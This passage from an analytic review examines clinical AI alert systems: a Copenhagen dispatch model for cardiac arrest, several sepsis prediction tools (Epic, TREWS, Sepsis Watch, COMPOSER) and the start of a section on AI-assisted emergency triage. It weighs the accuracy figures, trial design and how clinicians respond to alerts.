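| | Model, 2014 recordings | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, 2014 | Dispatchers, trial period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 17.8% | 33.0% | 55.8% |

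The transfer gap was therefore close to zero, at least within one city. But the alerts made little apparent difference to what dispatchers did. They recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers started CPR instructions in 64.8 percent of calls with visible alerts and 61.9 percent of calls without, also not a significant difference.

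### Did dispatchers ignore a good tool?

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers hadn't complied with the alerts, and regretted not training them more. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) go further in *To explain or not to explain?*, writing that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts. But dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of the arrests for which they saw an alert, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

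The problem is that the team analysed calls that were easier than average. They randomised 5,242 alerts, then excluded 4,588, mostly because there had been no cardiac arrest. They also left out repeat calls, calls from the police, arrests in front of an ambulance crew and cases in which someone had started CPR before the call. The remaining 654 calls were all confirmed arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests without any help, compared with 77.5 percent of all arrests during the trial period.

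The model and the dispatcher depend on the same conversation, so both are likely to go wrong if a caller insists that the patient is breathing normally. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues summarise a later analysis of the model's misses, which found that callers had presented a different condition in 31 percent of them and described normal breathing in 28 percent. Another 23 percent involved a language barrier. Dispatchers have trouble with the same kinds of call. Zicari and colleagues report that the people and the model missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer.

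Dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5 percent of the analysed arrests, so perfect use of the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The team had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. They took that figure from the 2019 study, where it was roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers across all arrests, including those the model missed. The trial also had slightly fewer calls per group than the planned 356.

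Halving the number of missed arrests would have been a more realistic target, but with groups of this size, the trial had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting that. It would have needed about 1,740 arrests per group, or around seven years of calls at the same pace, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 percentage points, which was the observed difference. The counts give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better, so the alerts might have done nothing or might have prevented more than half of the misses.

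Still, the usual reading is partly right. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 cardiac arrests in the alert group, and they would have missed none if they had acted on every alert. At the control group's rate, they would have missed about 30, so the best estimate is that alerts helped with about eight patients, which leaves a real action gap. But the evidence that dispatchers ignored correct alerts is limited to those 22 calls in 16 months, and the published figures don't show how many of those dispatchers noticed the alert, considered it and decided against it.

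The alerts failed to speed up recognition, and the ceiling doesn't explain why. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. Calls varied so much that the trial could have missed a gain of five or ten seconds, but a gain of more than about 15 seconds looks unlikely. One possible reason is that the protocol required dispatchers to repeat two questions after an alert, which takes up some of the time the alert saves.

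Across both groups, dispatchers recognised 600 arrests but started CPR instructions in only 414 calls. At least 186 recognised arrests therefore went without instructions, more than three times the number that dispatchers failed to recognise. Some of these callers couldn't reach the patient, and about a quarter of all callers in the trial were health workers, who may not have needed instructions. Even so, a more sensitive model would not have helped in these calls, because the dispatcher had already recognised the arrest.

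### What an alert was worth to a dispatcher

Only 17.8 percent of the model's alerts were true. Its sensitivity and specificity match those in the worked example with 10,000 patients, but cardiac arrests made up just 0.7 percent of the calls it processed. By the base-rate formula, a model with this sensitivity and specificity produces mostly false alerts when the condition is that rare. When dispatchers themselves thought a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8 percent of the time.

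Dispatchers most need to know how often an alert is right when they disagree with it. Blomberg and colleagues don't report this, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Across both groups, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 flagged arrests, and 1,519 false alerts were for calls to which they had sent less than a full cardiac arrest response. So when dispatchers disagreed with an alert, it was right about 54 times in 1,573, or 3.4 percent of the time. The estimate is rough because failing to recognise an arrest isn't quite the same as sending a smaller response, and because the 54 leave out any missed arrests among the excluded calls. Even so, a dispatcher who went with their own judgement over an alert would nearly always have been right.

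Dispatchers would also have had very little chance to learn when to trust the model. The 2,581 alerts assigned to the visible group averaged about 40 per dispatcher over the whole trial, and about seven of those 40 were true. A dispatcher received an alert for an arrest they would otherwise have missed roughly once every three years. Zicari and colleagues add that ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they found. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, dispatchers had little basis for trusting their intuitions about the alerts.

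The system was also often unavailable because its servers were too small, so the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls, or about three quarters. The downtime was spread evenly between arrests and other calls, so it shouldn't have biased the trial. But if we count the arrests in unprocessed calls as missed, the model's sensitivity falls from 85 to about 64 percent, which is below the dispatchers' own, and a test on stored recordings would not reveal this drop.

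Zicari and colleagues, who included members of the trial team, offer several hypotheses that still need testing about why dispatchers may not have followed the alerts. Dispatchers may not have trusted a system that couldn't explain its alerts, or may have seen it as a way of catching their mistakes. They may also have become tired of false alerts. The alert may have been too easy to overlook, perhaps because dispatchers had helped to design it and preferred something that put less pressure on them. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed research published up to August 2026 and included 18 studies, none of which set out to learn dispatchers' reasons.

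Amann and colleagues consider whether explanations, such as displaying the words that triggered an alert, would help dispatchers judge it quickly. But they also cite experiments in which explanations didn't make people more likely to follow a model and made its errors harder to spot. When an alert disagrees with the dispatcher, it has only a 3.4 percent chance of being right, so it isn't clear that dispatchers should trust the alerts more.

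### Fifty-four arrests and 1,519 extra responses

It can make sense for dispatchers to act on every alert even when most are wrong, because missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert in both groups would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised.

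Survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital is generally below 10 percent, so 54 more recognitions would probably have meant a handful more survivors at most. The extra responses come to about three a day in a region of 1.8 million people, and would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent. That seems reasonable when vehicles are available, but when they aren't, one of those 28 responses could delay help for someone with a stroke. The 2.7 percent covers only ambulances, and a full response also ties up a physician-staffed vehicle. A false alert could also lead a caller to start CPR on someone who doesn't need it, though that person would usually react before much harm was done.

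Nobody measured whether other patients would have waited longer. The team had randomised thousands of false alerts as well as true ones, so they could have partly answered this by checking whether dispatchers who saw a false alert sent more full responses than those who didn't. Instead they excluded false alerts from the main analysis and reported the 1,519 as a single total for both groups. The trial therefore provides some evidence about the action gap but almost none about the harm gap.

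### Dispatch AI since the trial

A Swedish team built a similar model and tested it on 851 arrests from 2018. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that it recognised 36 percent of them within a minute, compared with 25 percent for dispatchers, but the two did about equally well by the end of the calls. The model caught 52 arrests that dispatchers missed, and dispatchers caught 38 that the model missed. Combining them could therefore catch more arrests than either does alone, though this test also used recordings.

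Dispatch centres have also improved recognition without AI. In one Danish programme in the same review, managers trained dispatchers to follow an existing but rarely used protocol on every call, and recognition rose from 82 to 93 percent. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* describes another programme, in which teaching, simulation and feedback raised recognition from 89 to 95 percent. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. They suggest that a centre should try training before buying a model, or at least alongside it.

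Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of dispatch AI, and its results were better. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied how dispatchers in Sweden choose between two or more lower-priority patients when one ambulance becomes free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button, and in about half of the cases the screen marked the one the model ranked at highest risk. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs. Dispatchers were correct in 68.3 percent of 660 situations with the model's advice and 62.5 percent of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time.

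This model was not especially accurate, with C-indexes (equivalent to the AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes) ranging from 0.58 to 0.75. But dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient it ranked first 80.9 percent of the time when they could see the advice, compared with 54.0 percent when they couldn't. The setting probably helped, because dispatchers asked for the advice when they needed it and, since one patient had to get the ambulance anyway, following it never required an extra vehicle. They also had much more room to improve than the Copenhagen dispatchers, because their unaided choices were only a little better than chance.

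Giving dispatchers more information about an alert may not change how they respond to it. The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low, but dispatchers followed high-confidence and low-confidence advice about equally often. If they had always followed the high-confidence advice, they would have been right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for the low-confidence advice.

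The result is fragile, however. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues found that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button again when they didn't get advice, which would explain the uneven groups. Lee and colleagues judge this trial to be at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial to raise some concerns. Neither trial showed that more patients survived.

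Dispatch centres have not waited for better evidence. Copenhagen put its model into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out in January 2021. *Survey* (Carey, 2026), which draws on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals, reports that 42 percent of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The respondents thought centres should first use AI for routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

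Seattle has used Corti's technology for a riskier purpose, helping dispatchers decide which callers don't need a rapid response (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). A wrong suggestion there could leave a seriously ill person waiting, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could send an unneeded ambulance. Neither randomised trial tested Seattle's use. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), the fire department began using the technology on live medical calls in 2023 without having addressed concerns in a 2019 memo about possible bias based on accents, disabilities and race. Copenhagen's results support the concern about accents, since the model there missed more arrests when callers had a heavy dialect or didn't speak Danish. Experts have called on Seattle to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

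## Sepsis alerts: the Epic model and systems with a planned response

Researchers could tell which Copenhagen calls the model got right because they could confirm whether the patient's heart had stopped. Sepsis predictions are much harder to score, because sepsis often starts with a fever, a fast pulse or confusion, all of which have many other causes, and no single test confirms it. Hospitals still have good reason to want a warning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

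### Deciding when sepsis began

To test a prediction, researchers need to know when the sepsis started, which they can only work out afterwards. Most use an international definition called Sepsis-3. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied it to hospital records. They counted a patient as having sepsis if staff suspected an infection and the patient's organ failure score worsened by at least two points at some time between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it. Records don't show what staff suspected, so the researchers inferred suspicion if staff had tested a body fluid for bacteria and given at least two doses of antibiotics.

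The reference answer is therefore partly a record of what clinicians did. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having had it. If a model raised an alert for that patient and staff ignored it, the alert would count as a false alarm, even though acting on it might have helped the patient.

Which patients count as having sepsis also depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues ran the current version of a widely used model in silent mode on 198,494 hospital visits and scored it against three definitions. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under a definition based on American quality-reporting rules (2,366 cases). The quality-reporting definition produced the highest AUROC but not the highest positive predictive value. At thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, 6.8 percent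 of flagged patients had sepsis by that definition, compared with 11.4 percent by Sepsis-3, which counted more than twice as many cases.

Doctors may also want to act well before the official onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Sepsis is probably easier to suspect in a written case than on a busy shift, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But a warning three hours before the official onset could still come too late to help.

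### The first Epic model

Epic is an American company whose patient record software had 42 percent of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model weighted facts from the patient's record, such as age, test results and medications, and combined them into a score from 0 to 100. It updated the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and hospitals chose the score that would trigger an alert.

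*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Dutta and colleagues add that at a threshold of six, the model had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. Together, these figures imply that the model flagged nearly one in five hospitalisations and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

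At least some of the shortfall came from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results at other hospitals were also disappointing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. The first model therefore seems to have had a real drop in accuracy at new hospitals, though the mix of definitions makes its size hard to judge.

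### Learning from the doctor's own orders

A model can also score well by detecting what doctors already suspect. In a hypothetical case, a 66-year-old woman arrives at 2 pm with a fever and confusion. At 2:20, a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures, which test for bacteria, and a lactate level, which can show that her tissues are short of oxygen. At 2:40, the doctor orders antibiotics. The model treats antibiotics as a sign of sepsis because patients in its development data who received them were more likely to have it. Her risk score rises from four to eight, and an alert appears at 3 pm. At 4:30, a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis.

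A researcher who uses the patient's highest score before 4:30 will record a correct prediction made an hour and a half early. But the doctor had suspected an infection 40 minutes before the alert arrived and ordered treatment 20 minutes before it. The AUROC would be the same if the doctor had suspected nothing and the alert had saved the patient's life.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the first Epic model's performance depended on its later predictions. It scored the model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, each time discarding more of those predictions.

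| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis, which are useless as warnings. The second row is the usual test. The third comes closest to measuring whether the model gave staff new information, and on that test the model did no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of these hospitalisations, so flagging patients at random would also have been right about 5 percent of the time. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered fluids, antibiotics, cultures or a lactate level before the patient met the definition.

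Becker's Hospital Review reports that Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects some of the model's data reflect clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis. Epic responded that organisations using the same model with different workflows had published findings of positive effects on patients.

The doctors' orders probably explain only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Between the second and third tests, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop may therefore come from having to predict earlier, when the record contains less information. Removing antibiotics from the inputs would make a model less dependent on doctors, but early sepsis would still be hard to detect.

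### Zero minutes' warning in Houston

Most of the Michigan patients were hospital inpatients. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) instead studied the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. An alert interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient who scored six or more. In 2023, the departments had 145,885 adult visits, and 5,433 of those patients had sepsis at some point during their stay.

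The model raised an alert for 2,253 of the patients with sepsis, but half of these alerts came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 550 patients, or 10 percent of those with sepsis, met the definition of sepsis within six hours after an alert. The paper reports a higher sensitivity of 14.7 percent for that window because it excludes patients whose alerts came too early or too late. The positive predictive value was 7.6 percent, so sepsis followed within six hours of only about 1 in 13 alerts.

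Staff also treated 3,180 patients for sepsis without an alert. The study couldn't show how many of the other sepsis patients they would have recognised unaided, and the live alerts may have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis. Ostermayer and colleagues still think it unlikely that doctors would have missed every case the model flagged early.

These conditions encourage alert fatigue, since staff keep having to close alerts that are wrong or that concern patients they are already treating. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes the low rate to workload as well as the model. Glauser, in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, quotes a Boston emergency physician who compares closing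 the pop-ups in a patient's record to a sword fight. As in Copenhagen, it may be reasonable to doubt any particular alert. The danger is that staff stop reading the alerts, and keep ignoring them after a better model is installed behind the same pop-up.

### Epic's current version

Epic released a second version in 2022, and the first version's results are a poor guide to its performance. The new version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original, so the Houston results remain relevant to them.

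Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold at each to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
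| AUROC before staff's first sepsis-related order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before staff's first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Score threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The comparison may slightly favour the new version because its alerts were live, while the old version ran silently. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert would then count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch, though, so this effect was probably small.

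The new version also seems much less dependent on doctors' orders, and that dependence was the main flaw Kamran and colleagues identified. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues discarded predictions made after staff first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate level. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they looked only at predictions made before cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, which leaves open whether the model still depends on lactate orders.

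The model appears to work best in emergency departments. In Dutta and colleagues' study, its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 there, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Some of that advantage comes from the many emergency patients with minor problems, whom nobody would suspect of having sepsis. Among patients whom emergency doctors went on to admit, the AUROC over the whole visit was 0.75. Sepsis is itself a reason for admission, so 0.75 may understate the model's performance, but it is probably a better measure than the overall 0.89 of how the model handles patients about whom doctors are unsure.

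The first hour is another weak point. Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis definition within the hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If we count them as missed, the model's sensitivity in Michigan falls from 60 to 42 percent. Many of them may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a department that is slow to take blood will get less from the model, whatever the model's AUROC.

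The thresholds in the table also differ between hospitals, which matters to a hospital planning to copy a setting from elsewhere. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases at Emory was more than twice the one needed to catch the same share in Michigan.

### One patient, hundreds of scores

The current version rescores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Most studies reduce these scores to one per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began or the patient went home, but staff have to deal with the alerts as they arrive.

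*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared counting by patient with counting by prediction across 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, with the model in silent mode. The patient-level AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for each true one. An hour-by-hour evaluation of each stay, which tested whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

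Counting by patient makes the model look more accurate than it is because it evaluates patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis usually had much shorter stays, so they had fewer chances to trigger a false alert.

But 0.62 is probably too low for an emergency department. The team hadn't adjusted the model to local patients, and they left out the first two hours, when alerts were most common. They also calculated accuracy separately for each hour and averaged the results, so the score didn't reflect the model's ability to assign higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. Wong and colleagues, who also evaluated individual predictions, got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Even so,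 they estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one such case.

Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alert could suppress the one that would have come just before the patient got worse. The median stay for patients without sepsis was 4.7 hours, so an eight-hour silence could easily outlast an emergency department visit. A hospital may still prefer this to dozens of repeat alerts, but silencing them also affects which patients the system misses.

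None of these three studies tested whether patients did better. They show that the second version has a much smaller transfer gap than the first and can warn staff before they act, but they don't show whether the warnings change what staff do.

### TREWS and Sepsis Watch

Other hospitals planned what staff would do with an alert while still developing the system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that nurses and intensive care doctors contributed throughout the development of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which came from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* draws on interviews with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. The new system covered treatment management as well as detection, and it prompted a clinician to evaluate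 each alert.

Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins followed 590,736 patients whom TREWS monitored at five hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that they focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, which avoids much of the problem in the Michigan study. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had in-hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7 percent in relative terms, after adjustment for how ill they were. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that mortality was 4.5 points lower for patients whom the system also marked as high risk, and notes that several researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company in this field.

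Every patient in the study had an alert, and the comparison is between prompt confirmation and slow or absent confirmation, so it can't show how many people would have died without TREWS. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that late confirmation may be a sign of a small or overwhelmed team, whose patients might do worse anyway. A doctor might also hesitate over a patient with unusual symptoms, who could be harder to diagnose and treat. The researchers adjusted for many differences, but hospital records are unlikely to show how stretched a particular team was at the time of an alert.

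At Duke University Hospital, nurses monitored the output of a system called Sepsis Watch and phoned emergency doctors about patients who needed attention. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes the six-month pilot. The system updated risk scores hourly and checked every five minutes for patients who already met sepsis criteria. About 14 patients a day met the criteria and another measure put seven at high risk, a manageable number for someone whose job includes monitoring the list. The system was running 99.3 percent of the time, unlike the Copenhagen model, which missed a quarter of calls.

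Sepsis Watch was also accurate in another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments there and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. But the study tested only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Duke's nurses and phone calls would work as well elsewhere. Researchers had not reported any effects on patients by January 2024, according to Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

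### COMPOSER and the nurse's reply

Boussina and colleagues studied their own model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. It predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. If the patient's data differ too much from its development data, it labels the case indeterminate and raises no alert. In earlier tests, its AUROC was 0.938 to 0.945. When the threshold was set to catch 80 percent of cases, its positive predictive value was 20 percent, so about four in five alerts were still likely to be false.

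The team spent about six months surveying nurses, teaching them about the model and changing the alert in response to their comments, while doctors reviewed the model's output in silent mode. They sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart in time. The nurse saw the main reasons for the alert and could reply that they didn't suspect an infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. If they chose the last reply, they could message the doctor from the same screen. The alert did not appear once staff had started the hospital's standard package of sepsis care.

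The departments had 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed 5.9 percent without replying and said they would notify a doctor in more than half of cases.

In the first five months, 9.5 percent of the 1,152 patients with sepsis died in hospital. The expected rate was 11.4 percent, based on a statistical model of the previous two years that accounted for the season, crowding and how ill patients were. Boussina and colleagues calculate that 22 more patients survived than expected. Staff completed the care package for 53.4 percent of patients, compared with an expected 48.4 percent.

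The estimate of 22 lives depends heavily on the statistical model's prediction. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3 percent, so it fell by only 0.8 percentage points, equivalent to about nine patients. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a predicted rise in deaths that didn't happen. Some adjustment makes sense because sepsis tends to be worse in winter, when the alerts began, but there was no comparison group of similar patients without alerts at the same time. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, although care improved at both.

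Boussina and colleagues suggest that nurses' messages to doctors explain the benefit, because patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. In their example of an 80-year-old man, the expected wait for antibiotics was 7.7 hours with that reply and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But the expected wait was also shorter, about 8.5 hours, when the nurse replied that treatment or tests were already under way, which the alert can't have started. The replies may mostly reflect whether a patient had an obvious infection.

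The team also didn't measure what happened to flagged patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so the harm gap is unknown, as it was in Copenhagen. If the predictive value was still 20 percent, nearly 190 of the 235 patients flagged each month would not have had sepsis. Some may have received antibiotics they didn't need, or taken a doctor's time away from other patients.

The San Diego group later added a large language model to read clinical notes when COMPOSER is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares 2,539 alerts before the change with 1,978 after it. The share of alerts for which staff suspected no infection fell from 25–30 percent to 18–22 percent. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this change was not significant.

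Staff may disagree with fewer alerts because the new version raises fewer false alarms, or because it uses notes that contain what doctors and nurses already think. If a doctor has written "possible pneumonia, will start antibiotics", staff are likely to agree with an alert based on that note. Models that learn from clinicians' orders have the same problem. A rise in agreement can't distinguish the two explanations, but testing the new version only on notes written before anyone mentioned an infection would help.

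### Faster care from a less accurate model

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a commercial model performed worse in the two emergency departments of a children's health system than the vendor had claimed. When the model flagged a child, an alert interrupted the nurse and led staff to call a huddle to discuss whether the child had sepsis.

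After the alerts began, children with sepsis got their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. The 30-day death rate fell from 6.1 percent (45 of 741 children) to 4.7 percent (52 of 1,114), but chance could explain that difference. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28 to 0.34 percent. If staff had started to identify milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

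Care got somewhat faster despite the model's transfer gap. A team in a huddle can dismiss a false alert by looking at the child, which makes a mediocre model easier to tolerate. But the huddle also takes several people away from other patients, and the published summary doesn't include how much time that took.

### What made the difference

The systems with a planned response have better evidence of benefit than the Epic model, but they differ from it in several other ways. The figures below come from different hospitals and use different definitions and thresholds, so small differences between them mean little. The predictive value for TREWS comes from a review, *Transforming sepsis management*.

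| System | Positive predictive value | Response to an alert | Evidence about patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | 12% in Michigan | Pop-up for doctors and nurses in Houston | Mixed |
| Epic, current version | 13–26% | Left to each hospital | Accuracy studies only |
| TREWS | About 27% | Clinician evaluates the alert and manages treatment | Fewer deaths after prompt confirmation |
| COMPOSER | 20% | Nurse replies and can message a doctor | Fewer deaths than predicted |

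Accuracy probably explains some of the contrast. The first Epic model caught a third of cases in Michigan, and a plan for responding to alerts can't help patients who never trigger one. But the current Epic model has a predictive value similar to COMPOSER's, though at a lower sensitivity. None of these studies has shown that the current model saves lives, and we can't tell from its AUROC whether it does.

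The best evidence that the response matters comes from a trial of a poor model, Epic's original score. In this small, single-centre randomised trial, mentioned by Boussina and colleagues, patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when their care used the score. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as the patients' clinicians. Pharmacists prepare the antibiotics, so they may have shortened the delay in treatment even when the doctor already suspected sepsis.

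Dutta and colleagues describe another study that favours Epic's score, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44 percent after a hospital introduced alerts. This study is less reliable because the hospital identified cases from billing codes, and staff who were thinking more about sepsis may have recorded milder cases.

COMPOSER benefited from stopping its alerts once staff had begun sepsis care. Ostermayer and colleagues describe no such filter for the Houston alert, and half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. A hospital could add such a filter without changing the model. It would reduce the number of correct alerts, which would make the system look worse on some measures, but it would spare doctors the alerts they need least.

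Sending alerts to nurses also spread the work among them. COMPOSER produced roughly three alerts per 100 emergency visits, not far below Houston, where five visits in 100 had an alert. But each nurse received only 1.65 a month, few enough to take seriously. The result might not hold in a hospital with ten other alert systems or too few nurses.

Randomised evidence is starting to appear, but it covers speed of treatment more than survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which 68 percent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine learning alerts, compared with about 60 percent under usual care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts of various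 kinds. Many of the same doubts apply to that figure because it combines different study designs.

Improvements after a hospital introduces a sepsis alert are hard to credit to the model, mainly because the hospital also trains its nurses, holds meetings about sepsis and starts checking how quickly patients get antibiotics. Danish dispatchers improved after a similar programme that used no AI. To find out what the model adds, a hospital could give all its teams the same training and meetings, then randomly assign some teams to alerts from the model and others to alerts from a simple rule based on pulse, temperature and blood pressure.

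## AI support for emergency triage

A sepsis alert concerns one patient at a time, but triage determines the order in which all patients get care. In a few minutes with each arrival, the triage nurse asks what happened, measures pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level, and watches how the patient moves, breathes and talks. The nurse then decides how long the patient can safely wait, often with the next patient already standing there.

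Many departments record the decision on a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* describes level 1 as patients who need immediate life-saving treatment and level 5 as those whose treatment can safely wait. *Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting*, a file of instructions for language models, sets out the steps for reaching a level:

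1. If the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, such as help with breathing, assign level 1.
2. If they are at high risk of getting worse, confused, or in severe pain or distress, assign level 2.
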